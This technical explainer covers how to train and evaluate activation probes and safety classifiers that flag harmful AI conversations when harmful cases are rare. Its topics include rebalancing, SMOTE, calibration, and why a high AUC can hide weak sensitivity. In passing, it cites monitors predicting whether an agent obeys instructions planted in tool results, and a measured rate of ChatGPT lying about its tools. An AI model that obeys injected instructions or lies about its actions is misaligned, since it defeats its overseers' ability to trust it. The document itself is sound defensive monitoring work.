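For learning how harmful cases differ from controls, a dataset with 100 harmful cases and 100,000 controls is only about as useful as one with 200 of each. Several techniques are meant to make up for the shortage of harmful cases by rebalancing the classes. They reliably raise the scores a probe assigns, but they often don't improve its ranking of conversations.

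### The number of harmful cases sets the limit

Suppose a developer wants to measure how far apart harmful cases and controls lie along one direction in the activations. If the values have the same standard deviation σ in both classes, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

Here n₁ is the number of harmful cases and n₀ the number of controls. For 100 harmful cases, the error is 0.141σ with 100 controls, 0.105σ with 1,000 and 0.100σ with 100,000. With 200 harmful cases and 1,000 controls, it would fall to 0.077σ, which is lower than any number of controls could achieve with only 100 harmful cases. Large numbers of controls are still useful for covering unusual kinds of harmless conversation and for measuring low false-alarm rates.

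In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), Gary King and Langche Zeng recommended that researchers studying wars and other rare political events collect every event but only a sample of the non-events, and then correct the fitted model for the sampling.

The correction is possible because of how logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, handles prevalence. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a conversation is harmful have two parts:

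log-odds of harm = log(prevalence odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable a conversation's activations are in a harmful case as in a control. The prevalence odds are the same for every conversation, so training puts their logarithm into the probe's intercept b. That part of b is 0 for a balanced training set and log(1/9,999), or −9.21, when one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. The weights w represent the likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on prevalence.

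Because the constant is so low, most harmful conversations may score below 0.5. They may still rank above nearly all the controls, in which case a lower threshold would catch them, so low scores alone don't show that the model failed to learn.

Art Owen's *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (2007) examines what happens when the harmful cases stay fixed and the number of controls grows without limit. The intercept falls towards minus infinity, but under mild conditions the weights converge to finite values. Those values depend on the harmful cases only through their average, so 100 harmful cases give the same weights as a single case at that average. If half the cases were phishing and half were sabotage, the probe would be fitted to a point between them that might resemble neither. Training a separate probe for each kind of harm avoids this.

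### Weights, copies and discarded controls

Class weights multiply the loss on each harmful case by a factor r. Random oversampling puts r copies of each harmful case in the training set, which produces the same total loss. Random undersampling keeps one in every r harmless cases. When a linear probe describes the data well, all three methods raise its intercept by about log r and leave its weights nearly unchanged, apart from random error.

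Undersampling saves computation but loses information, because it discards controls that weighting would keep. Cutting 1,000 controls to 100 to match 100 harmful cases would raise the standard error in the earlier example from 0.105σ to 0.141σ.

Rebalancing can also improve training. Many probes are trained on small batches of cases. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, more than 99% of batches of 64 would contain no harmful case, whereas oversampling puts some in every batch. Training usually penalises large weights too, and this penalty can outweigh the small contribution of a few harmful cases to the average loss. Increasing their contribution has much the same effect as weakening the penalty, so a fair comparison of methods requires tuning the penalty separately for each.

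SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new cases instead of copying old ones. It picks a harmful case x_i and one of its nearest harmful neighbours x_j, usually from the closest five, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them:

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1

If the two activations were (2, 1) and (4, 5) and λ were 0.25, the new case would be (2.5, 2).

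The new points fill in the space between known harmful cases but can't show what harm looks like elsewhere. They also vary too little. If x_j were a randomly chosen harmful case, the new points would have only two-thirds of the original variance. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the method, describes work by Blagus and Lusa in which SMOTE was less effective than random undersampling for most classifiers on high-dimensional data. SMOTE may also work poorly for probes, which take in thousands of numbers per token.

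Focal loss gives more weight to cases that the classifier currently gets wrong. Lin and colleagues introduced it for finding objects in images, where background regions vastly outnumber objects. If p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, the loss is:

FL = −α(1 − p)^γ log p

The constant α can differ between the classes, and γ is often 2. With γ = 0, focal loss is an ordinary weighted loss. Suppose a probe assigns 0.99 to the correct label on each of 10,000 easy controls, but only 0.1 on one harmful case. With α = 1 and γ = 0, the controls contribute a total of about 100 to the loss and the harmful case contributes 2.3. With γ = 2, the controls contribute 0.01 and the harmful case 1.9.

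Focal loss gives hard controls more weight than ordinary chat, which is usually what a developer wants. But a harmful conversation mislabelled as a control also looks like a hard control, so focal loss gives labelling errors more weight too.

### Whether rebalancing improves detection

Medical researchers have tested these methods on models that predict disease. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues used logistic regression to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant. They trained models on data from 2,695 women, 518 of whom had malignant tumours, and on versions of that data rebalanced by undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. On 674 other women, the average AUC was between 0.79 and 0.80 for every version.

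At a threshold of 0.5, the model trained on the original data caught only 31% of malignant tumours, with a specificity of 96%. Rebalancing the data gave similar results to lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. Both approaches raised sensitivity to between 69% and 75% and reduced specificity to between 74% and 78%.

Later studies have mostly found the same. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical data sets covering more than 600,000 patients. Compared with training on the original data, oversampling lowered AUC by 0.002, undersampling by 0.004 and SMOTE by 0.01, and all three made the predicted probabilities less accurate. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated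 18 kinds of data set and included random forests and other flexible methods. In every scenario, models trained without rebalancing gave probabilities at least as reliable as those of rebalanced models.

The choice of measure helps explain why SMOTE is still popular. In Intharah and colleagues' benchmark, SMOTE beat training without resampling in 83.5% of comparisons on the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, which depends on the threshold. It won 49.7% of comparisons on AUC and only 34.3% on AUPRC.

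Resampling has helped in some studies. Intharah and colleagues cite a benchmark by Kovács on 104 data sets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees and from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines. Another study they cite found that balancing helped weak classifiers but not strong ones. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that SMOTE raised the average score of strong classifiers from 0.850 to 0.867, but on only five data sets.

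A linear probe is a logistic regression, so the ovarian cancer result is relevant to it. However, that model used three measurements per patient, whereas a probe may use thousands. Even the rarest outcomes in these medical studies occurred in 1 to 2% of cases, far more often than one in 10,000. Rebalancing is easy enough for developers to test on their own data, as long as they compare a probe trained on rebalanced data with one trained on the original data, and adjust the second probe's threshold so that both have the same false-alarm rate.

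A test on safety classifiers shows that comparisons of training strategies can be hard to interpret. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses, of which 3.66% were harmful. They fine-tuned five text classifiers with each of six strategies: the standard loss, a weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss. Oversampling and undersampling raised the harmful share to 20%, which still left four harmless pairs for each harmful one.

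No training strategy was best for every classifier. The researchers selected the standard loss for DeBERTa-v3, oversampling for Prompt-Guard-2 and WildGuard, a weighted loss for Llama Guard 3, and focal loss for LAYA. Llama Guard 3 had an AUPRC of 0.885 on the test set, compared with 0.646 to 0.706 for the others, but it may have scored higher because it is a better model for the task rather than because of the weighted loss. The paper reports test results only for the selected strategies, so the size of any gain over the standard loss is unknown.

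The selection rule may also have favoured rebalancing. Mishra and colleagues chose the strategy with the highest sensitivity on validation data and used F1 to settle near-ties. A strategy can raise sensitivity just by raising every score. AUPRC would have better shown whether a strategy improved the ranking.

### Correcting scores from balanced training

A probe trained on equal numbers of harmful cases and controls gives scores that would be right if half of all conversations were harmful. To correct them, the developer replaces the prevalence odds of the training set with those of real traffic. The likelihood ratio is the same in both, so it cancels out when one log-odds is subtracted from the other:

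z_training = log(likelihood ratio) + log(training odds)

z_deployment = log(likelihood ratio) + log(deployment odds)

z_deployment = z_training − log(training odds / deployment odds)

With balanced training and a prevalence of one in 10,000, the training odds are 1 and the deployment odds are 1/9,999. The correction is therefore log 9,999, or 9.21. A score of 0.99 has a logit of 4.60. Subtracting 9.21 gives −4.61, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 0.98%.

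The right-hand column of the table uses the rate of lying about tools that OpenAI's researchers measured in ChatGPT.

| Score after balanced training | Probability at 1 in 10,000 | Probability at 206.8 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 17% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% | 67% |
| 0.9999 | 50% | 95% |

The correction lowers every logit by the same amount, so the conversations stay in the same order. AUC and AUPRC on any given test set don't change, and neither does the list of the 100 highest-scoring conversations. The correction changes only the probability of harm that a reviewer sees for each conversation. Adjusting a reported precision for prevalence is a separate step that accounts for the mix of cases in the test set.

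The ovarian cancer study provides a check on the formula. Its original training data had 518 malignant tumours and 2,177 benign ones, so balancing the classes should have raised the logits by log(2,177/518), or 1.44. On the test set, van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that the rebalanced models' logits were 1.32 to 1.50 too high. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* also reports that models trained on artificially balanced data gave very poor probabilities, and proposes a correction that generally improved those probabilities in simulations and in data from a stroke trial.

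The subtraction is valid only if rebalancing changed only the proportions of the two classes. A developer who kept every hard control but only 1% of ordinary conversations would also have changed the mix of controls. Weighting each ordinary conversation by 100 during training would restore the mix. SMOTE changes the distribution of harmful cases, and Liu found that the subtraction did not correct the resulting probabilities.

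Focal loss distorts scores in another way, by pulling them towards 0.5. With γ = 2 and equal α for both classes, even a perfectly trained classifier would score a conversation with a 1% chance of being harmful at about 0.15. No single constant can correct this at every score.

In such cases the developer can recalibrate the probe on held-out data. Platt scaling fits a new slope and constant, replacing the probe's logit z with az + c. After SMOTE in Liu's study, it reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.061 to 0.021. Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration could not always repair the damage from rebalancing, but they adjusted only the constant, which would leave any error in the slope uncorrected, such as the exaggerated logits of a probe that has memorised its training cases.

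Liu also found that undersampling raised this gap from 0.008 to 0.395 on a data set in which 1.4% of cases were positive. He attributes most of the increase to the small size of the training set, about 50 cases, because a balanced random sample of the same size gave a similar gap of 0.397. But undersampling also produces a balanced random sample, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of balance. Balance alone could explain the result, because a classifier that had learned almost nothing from balanced data would give every case a score near 0.5, which is about 0.49 too high when only 1.4% are positive.

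### Synthetic harmful cases

Copies and interpolations contain only what is already in the data. A language model that writes new attacks, or rewrites known ones, can add forms of harm that the developer hasn't collected.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, used this approach to detect jailbreaks in several languages. They had language models translate English prompts, then translated the results back to check that the meaning had survived, and tested that the translated jailbreaks still worked as attacks. The dataset covered 11 languages, with 1,239 jailbreaks and 2,232 harmless prompts. The training loss gave extra weight to jailbreaks in languages with few examples. The text classifier had an F1 of 98.5%, and averaged 97.1% on languages it had not seen in training.

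The number of harmful cases in such a set overstates how much a detector can learn from it. If most of the attacks appeared in all 11 languages, 1,239 jailbreaks would represent little more than 100 distinct attacks. A detector could learn much more from them about how language varies than about how attacks vary. Developers should therefore count the original attacks as well as the generated versions when deciding how many weights their data can support.

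### Training on controls alone

A developer with no harmful cases can still model ordinary traffic and flag anything unusual. Min and colleagues built a detector this way from 200 harmless prompts. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, even unlabelled traffic would work for training, since 100 harmful conversations in a million would hardly affect the averages.

A detector that flags unusual activations would raise false alarms, because most unusual conversations are harmless. It would also miss any harmful conversation whose activations looked ordinary.

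*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of unsupervised probes. Like anomaly detectors, these probes learn from unlabelled examples. One method takes a question, such as whether a sequence of computer commands is suspicious, and makes two versions, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". It then looks for a direction in the activations along which the two versions consistently get opposite scores.

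The researchers trained on command sequences that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and tested how well each method separated safe sequences from malicious ones. With 99% or 100% safe training data, no method that learned from these sequences had an AUC above 0.75. Even that may be optimistic, because unsupervised training doesn't determine which end of a probe's scale means "malicious", and the researchers chose whichever end gave the higher AUC. A developer without any labelled harmful cases couldn't do this.

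The effect of imbalance depended on which class was missing. Two of the unsupervised methods, tested on solutions to school mathematics problems, did at least as well when all the training solutions were wrong as when half were. They did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct, which is closer to the situation of a developer who has only harmless traffic.

The most successful alternative used labels from an easier task. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple true and false statements about which of two numbers was larger, then applied it to the command sequences. Its AUC was 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B version. If the model is large enough, labelled examples from a related task may therefore be more useful than plenty of unlabelled traffic, though this comes from one test on two models.

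### Copies on both sides of the split

Oversampling before splitting the data can make test results misleading. Suppose a developer makes 20 copies of each of 50 harmful cases, then randomly assigns 80% of the data to training. Every harmful test case would almost certainly have a copy in the training set. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise 50 cases, so it would flag almost every harmful case in the test. Its sensitivity and AUC could be close to 100% even if the labels were random.

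The copies inflate other measures too. They give the test set 20 times as many harmful cases for each control, which raises precision. If the developer also sets the threshold on data containing these copies, a very high threshold will seem to catch every harmful case with few false alarms. In deployment, the same threshold could miss most new harmful cases.

SMOTE causes the same problem, but it is harder to notice because no two cases are identical. Each synthetic case lies between two real ones. With an 80% random split, at least one of those two is in the training set 96% of the time, usually along with other synthetic cases made from them.

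Resampling before splitting the data is a common mistake. Intharah and colleagues cite a review of research on predicting premature birth, which found more than 20 studies whose near-perfect results dropped sharply once the reviewers split the data before oversampling. Of the 110 papers they could read in full from a random sample of those using resampling methods such as SMOTE, 46 had resampled the whole data set before splitting it. After adjusting for when the papers appeared, they estimate that 37% of all such applications make this mistake, with a 95% interval of 26% to 48%.

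Developers should split the original cases first and rebalance only the training portion. In cross-validation, they need to repeat the rebalancing in each round, after setting aside that round's test cases.

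## Measuring sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Tests on held-out cases should measure a trained detector's sensitivity, with a realistic margin of error, at false-alarm rates the service can handle. Many papers emphasize AUC instead, but a detector with a high AUC can miss most harmful cases at those rates.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the detector. Its weights, layer, pooling rule and text formatting stay the same from here on. A developer who sees the results, changes the pooling and tests again is using the test set as training data.
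2. Score every held-out case once, and store the score with the case's label, its source and the original request it came from.
3. Draw the ROC curve.
4. Read off the sensitivity at false-alarm rates chosen in advance, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.
5. Attach an interval to every figure.
6. Break the results down by kind of harmful case and kind of control.

To draw the curve, the developer sorts all the cases by score and lowers the threshold past them one at a time. Each harmful case moves the curve up a step, and each control moves it a step to the right. With 1,000 controls, a step to the right is 0.1%, so the curve reaches a 1% false-alarm rate at the tenth control and has no points between zero and 0.1%. On a linear scale, everything below a 1% false-alarm rate takes up a hundredth of the width, so a logarithmic scale is needed to make that part of the curve readable.

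If the developer has already set a threshold on separate controls, the results should include both the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate at that threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set thresholds meant to allow at most 5% false alarms. On one test set, the detector caught 64% of positive cases with a false-alarm rate of only 0.7%, so the result was better than the intended rate would suggest. The results should also give specificity to enough decimal places to distinguish 99% from 99.9%, because the first means ten times as many false alarms.

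The breakdown by kind of control should use one threshold throughout, as a deployed detector does. Setting a separate threshold for each kind would fix the false-alarm rate at 1% for every kind and hide which kinds cause most of the false alarms.

For agents, the developer should also evaluate the steps before the harm separately from those after it. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) discusses the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in hospital patients. Its AUC was 0.87 over all predictions, 0.62 over those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, no better than chance, over those made before doctors had ordered a first test or treatment. Its predictions may have partly reflected the doctors' own suspicions. A detector that gives high scores only after an agent has visibly done something harmful could have a high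 AUC for the same reason.

### How a high AUC can hide a weak detector

AUC is the average sensitivity over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. The range from 50% to 51% counts as much as the range from 0% to 1%, even though a 50% rate would produce about 500,000 false alarms a day in the running example.

In the earlier model with two bell curves of equal width, a gap of d = 2.5 standard deviations gives an AUC of 0.96, which most readers would consider excellent. The next table shows the results of applying this detector to the running example's traffic.

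| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 89 | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 57% | 57 | 9,999 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 28% | 28 | 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 11% | 11 | 100 | 10% |

The part of the ROC curve below a 1% false-alarm rate contributes only 0.0044 to this AUC. If one control in 100 were a security question that scored higher than every real attack, the detector would catch no attacks at any false-alarm rate below 1%, but its AUC could still be 0.957.

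The AUC also doesn't determine the sensitivity at low false-alarm rates, because the two bell curves may have different widths. If some harmful cases are blatant and others subtle, their scores will spread widely, and the blatant ones will score above almost every control. If all of them look slightly suspicious, their scores will bunch together in a range that the highest-scoring controls also reach. The three detectors below have the same AUC.

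| Spread of harmful scores | AUC | Sensitivity at 1% false alarms | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half that of controls | 0.96 | 24% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| Same as controls | 0.96 | 57% | 28% | 11% |
| Twice that of controls | 0.96 | 79% | 67% | 55% |

Gao found an extreme case of a high AUC with zero sensitivity. Monitors predicted whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B would obey instructions planted in a tool result it had just read. One monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUC of 0.92. At the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Part of the gap arises because the AUC compares single attempts, while each case covers up to ten attempts at the same task. The threshold was also stricter than intended, as it produced no false alarms.

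A detector can have a higher AUC than another but lower sensitivity at a low false-alarm rate. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam probes on 1 to 10 spam emails and either an equal number of ordinary emails or 1,750. They tested the probes on text messages, which were absent from the training data. The probes trained on more ordinary emails had an AUC 0.012 higher on average, but their sensitivity at a 1% false-alarm rate was 3.1 percentage points lower. Differences this small could be due to chance, but a developer who looked only at AUC would have chosen the probes that caught less spam at that rate.

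### Partial AUC

Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-alarm rate f. Dividing it by f gives the average sensitivity over that range:

average sensitivity up to f = (area under the ROC curve from 0 to f) / f

This is also the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random control from the highest-scoring fraction f of controls. With d = 2.5 and f = 1%, the chance is 0.0044/0.01, or 44%. Random scores would give 0.5%.

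Sensitivity averaged over a range of false-alarm rates depends on more cases than sensitivity at a single rate, so it varies less between test sets. But the average depends mostly on the upper end of the range, because rates above 1% make up about nine-tenths of the width between 0.1% and 10%. He and colleagues therefore measure the area over this range with the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic scale, which gives 0.1% to 1% the same weight as 1% to 10%. For the detector with d = 2.5, the average sensitivity over the range is about 76% on the ordinary scale and 57% on the logarithmic one.

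Developers can also train a detector to maximise partial AUC. Gao tried this on a probe that predicts refusals, using false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%. The full AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for 10% false alarms, sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and the actual false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A version trained for a 5% limit had a lower sensitivity than the original, 57% instead of 72%. Gao had already seen the test results and treats the experiment as exploratory. It shows that a detector with a lower full AUC can perform better at the chosen threshold, but it is weak evidence that training on partial AUC reliably helps.

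### A probe for high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found a similar gap on more realistic data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues wanted to find conversations in which a mistake by the model could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The stakes depend on the situation, so a conversation can count as positive even if the model behaves well in it.

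For the training data, GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then about 8,000 messages that people in those situations might send, varying in language, length, tone and style. The researchers removed many messages that a simple word-counting classifier could label as high- or low-stakes from words such as "emergency" or "trivial". They trained probes on the activations of layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

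For testing, they used six existing collections, including medical transcripts, mental-health posts, conversations with tool use and red-team prompts in several languages. GPT-4o labelled these too. They discarded cases it rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence, and balanced each collection so that half the cases were high-stakes.

The best probe had a mean AUC above 0.91 but caught only about 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with about 55% for Llama-3.3-70B prompted to classify the text. The probe's low sensitivity is not surprising, because an AUC of 0.916 would give a sensitivity of 35% at that false-alarm rate if the scores for high-stakes and other cases followed bell curves of equal width. The paper gives the prompted model's mean AUC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, so the difference in AUC between the two detectors is unclear.

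The researchers conclude that neither the probes nor most of the text monitors could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They suggest using probes as a first filter with a false-alarm rate of 20 to 40%. In the running example, this filter would pass 200,000 to 400,000 harmless conversations a day to the next stage.

Discarding ambiguous cases made the test easier than real traffic, while errors in the labels would have made it harder. Human labels agreed with GPT-4o's in 86.7% of cases. That was higher than the 77.6% agreement between human annotators, but it still leaves room for many mistakes. Suppose a detector ranked every truly high-stakes case above every low-stakes one, but 2% of the controls were really high-stakes. To keep the measured false-alarm rate at 1%, the threshold would have to be high enough to exclude half of those mislabelled controls, and it would also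 exclude about half of the correctly labelled high-stakes cases. The measured sensitivity would be about 50%, while the AUC would be 0.99.

One of the six collections was also too small to measure sensitivity at a 1% false alarm rate. It had 86 cases, about 43 of them controls, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 2.3%. A sensitivity reported at 1% is therefore either the sensitivity with no false alarms or an interpolation.

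McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting raised the probe's mean AUC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than the prompted 70B model. They give these gains in AUC, so it is unclear how much sensitivity improved at a 1% false-alarm rate. Some of the probe's mistakes suggest why detection is difficult at such a low rate. For example, it classified a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". A few harmless conversations with high scores can raise the threshold needed to keep false alarms at 1%, and that threshold applies to every conversation.

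### Twelve small models

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) measured how much these results vary between models. It tested probes for harmful requests on 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models came from four families, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned version, and a version modified to remove the tendency to refuse.

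The simplest probe scored new prompts along the direction given by the average activation over 100 harmful prompts minus the average over 100 harmless ones. A second probe adjusted that direction to maximise a smooth approximation of AUC. The test set had 670 harmful prompts and 750 controls, 250 of which resembled harmful requests. Llorente-Saguer also ran four existing safety classifiers on the same test set.

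| Detector | AUC | Sensitivity at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 93% |
| Optimised probe, mean of 12 models | 0.982 | 80% |
| Difference-of-means probe, mean of 12 models | 0.975 | 71% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 58% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 30% |

These detectors rank in the same order on both measures, but their AUCs differ by at most 0.06 while their sensitivities differ by as much as 70 percentage points. ShieldGemma would miss about seven in ten harmful prompts at this false-alarm rate.

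Sensitivity also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. The difference-of-means probe had an AUC between 0.958 and 0.989 on every model, but its sensitivity ranged from 53% on one version of Qwen2.5 to 87% on one version of Llama-3.2. When Llorente-Saguer fitted the probe to the base version of Gemma-3 and applied it to the instruction-following version, AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.922, while sensitivity fell from 75% to 17.5%. A developer who rechecked only the AUC after updating a model might well have kept the old probe.

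Which controls are harder depends on the detector. The 250 look-alike controls were easier for the optimised probe than ordinary instructions were. Its average AUC for prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, was 0.979 against the look-alikes and 0.961 against ordinary instructions. For ShieldGemma, the look-alikes were harder.

It is worth testing a trivial detector on the same cases, because a probe's high AUC may come from a quirk of the data. In the data Llorente-Saguer used, the harmful prompts from one source all ended in a full stop, while the ordinary instructions almost never did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation mark had an AUC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training the probes, but a study that missed this pattern could have published an almost perfect result for a probe that detected full stops.

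The prompts were single, plainly worded requests in English, and 370 of the 670 harmful ones came from the same source as the training data. Disguised attacks and long conversations would probably be harder.

### Intervals for sensitivity and AUC

If a detector catches 19 of 20 harmful cases, its measured sensitivity is 95%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 99.9%. A detector with a true sensitivity at the lower end would catch 19 or more of 20 cases only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper end would catch 19 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. With 190 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to 91% to 97.6%. For the monitor that caught none of Gao's 38 cases, the interval runs from 0 to about 9%.

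The same method gives an interval for a false-alarm rate at a threshold set in advance. Seven false alarms on 750 controls is a rate of 0.9%, with an interval from about 0.4% to 1.9%.

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes that detect errors in tool calls, recommends AUC for comparing models with different error rates because class imbalance doesn't change it. This is true of its expected value, but with few harmful cases the estimate becomes much less precise. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives its standard error:

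SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

A is the AUC, n₁ is the number of harmful cases and n₀ is the number of controls. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) defines Q₁ as the chance that two random harmful cases both score higher than the same random control, and Q₂ as the chance that one random harmful case scores higher than two random controls. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUC of 0.95, Q₁ is 0.905 and Q₂ is 0.926.

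| Harmful cases | Controls | Standard error of an AUC of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.036 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.034 |
| 20 | 200,000 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.011 |

Once there are many controls, adding more hardly lowers the standard error of the AUC, because its formula simplifies to SE² ≈ (Q₂ − A²)/n₁, where n₁ is the number of harmful cases.

With 20 harmful cases, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate would run from 0.88 to 1.02, but an AUC can't exceed 1. Calculating the interval on the logit scale and converting back gives 0.82 to 0.99. In simulations for *Resolving power* (2023), the usual interval became less accurate as AUC rose. At an AUC of 0.95 with 1% of cases positive, the usual interval ran from 0.92 to 0.98 and the simulated interval from 0.929 to 0.967.

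A developer can also calculate beforehand how large the test set needs to be. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) gives an example in which the true AUC is 0.90 and the lower end of the confidence interval should be above 0.85. If the two classes are the same size and their scores are equally spread, 202 cases would give a 50% chance of this and 412 would give an 80% chance.

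### Resampling by independent case

When the developer sets the threshold using the test controls, the measured sensitivity has a second source of error. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold for Llorente-Saguer's 750 controls depends on the seven or eight that scored highest, and a different sample of controls would have given a different threshold.

The bootstrap accounts for uncertainty from both the choice of threshold and the limited sample of harmful cases. The developer draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all. They find the threshold again, recalculate the sensitivity, and repeat the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the model where the difference-of-means probe caught 53% of harmful prompts, Llorente-Saguer's bootstrap interval runs from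 33% to 62%. Treating the threshold as fixed would have given roughly 49% to 57%.

The bootstrap can't give a useful confidence interval for sensitivity when a detector catches every harmful case in the test set, because every resample then also gives 100%. If the detector catches 20 out of 20 harmful cases, the exact 95% interval is 83% to 100%.

Resampling should draw independent cases, such as original requests, and keep all versions of each one together. Suppose a test set has 200 harmful prompts, made by rewriting each of 20 requests ten times. If the detector always caught either all ten versions or none, the set would hold only as much information about sensitivity as 20 prompts. For a measured sensitivity of 95%, the standard error would be 4.9 percentage points instead of the 1.5 that a count of 200 suggests. With a correlation of ρ between versions of the same request, and m versions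 of each, the effective number of cases is:

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 would make the 200 prompts worth about 36.

### Comparing two detectors on the same cases

When two detectors are tested on the same cases, the cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. A paired comparison removes this shared variation, so it can detect smaller differences between the detectors.

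When two detectors are tested on the same harmful cases, only the cases that one caught and the other missed help show which is more sensitive. Suppose that at the same false-alarm rate, detector A catches 80 of 100 harmful cases and detector B catches 88. Their confidence intervals, 71 to 87% and 80 to 94%, overlap. If B caught 10 cases that A missed, and A caught 2 that B missed, two equally good detectors would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time. If the counts were 18 and 10, the figure would be about 18%. The totals are 80 and 88 either way, so readers can't judge the difference from a paper that gives only the totals.

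For AUC, the standard error of the difference is:

SE_difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

*Statistical validation of a deep learning algorithm for dental anomaly detection* (2024) uses a paired test to compare AUCs on dental X-rays, and counts an improvement as significant if it exceeds 1.64 times its standard error. If two detectors' AUCs each had a standard error of 0.034 and differed by 0.05, the difference would be 1.0 times its standard error with separate test sets. It would be 2.3 times its standard error if the detectors were tested on the same cases and the correlation r between their AUC estimates were 0.8.

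The bootstrap also works for paired comparisons if each resample contains the same cases for both detectors. Gao used it on high-stakes texts to compare a word-based classifier alone with the same classifier combined with a probe. Texts from the same medical specialty resemble each other, so he resampled whole specialties. At thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the combination caught 26 percentage points more of the positive cases (95% interval 15 to 43). At thresholds set for 10%, the gain was 8 points (95% interval −2 to 22). The combination's actual false-alarm rate at the 10% thresholds was 2.3%, compared with 5.0% for the word-based classifier, so the 8-point gain probably understates how much the probe added.

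## How class imbalance distorts the scores, and how to correct for it

Developers usually test detectors on sets with a far larger share of harmful cases than real traffic. Some measures are the same on both, while others differ a hundredfold. A short calculation converts test results into figures for real traffic, but its assumptions often fail.

### Which measures change with prevalence

The table shows how the running example's detector, with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, scores on a test set of 500 harmful and 500 control cases, and on a million conversations of which 100 are harmful. The last column shows a detector that never raises an alarm.

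| Measure | Balanced test set | Traffic at 1 in 10,000 | No alarms, same traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| Precision | 99% | 0.94% | undefined |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.94 | 0.094 | undefined |

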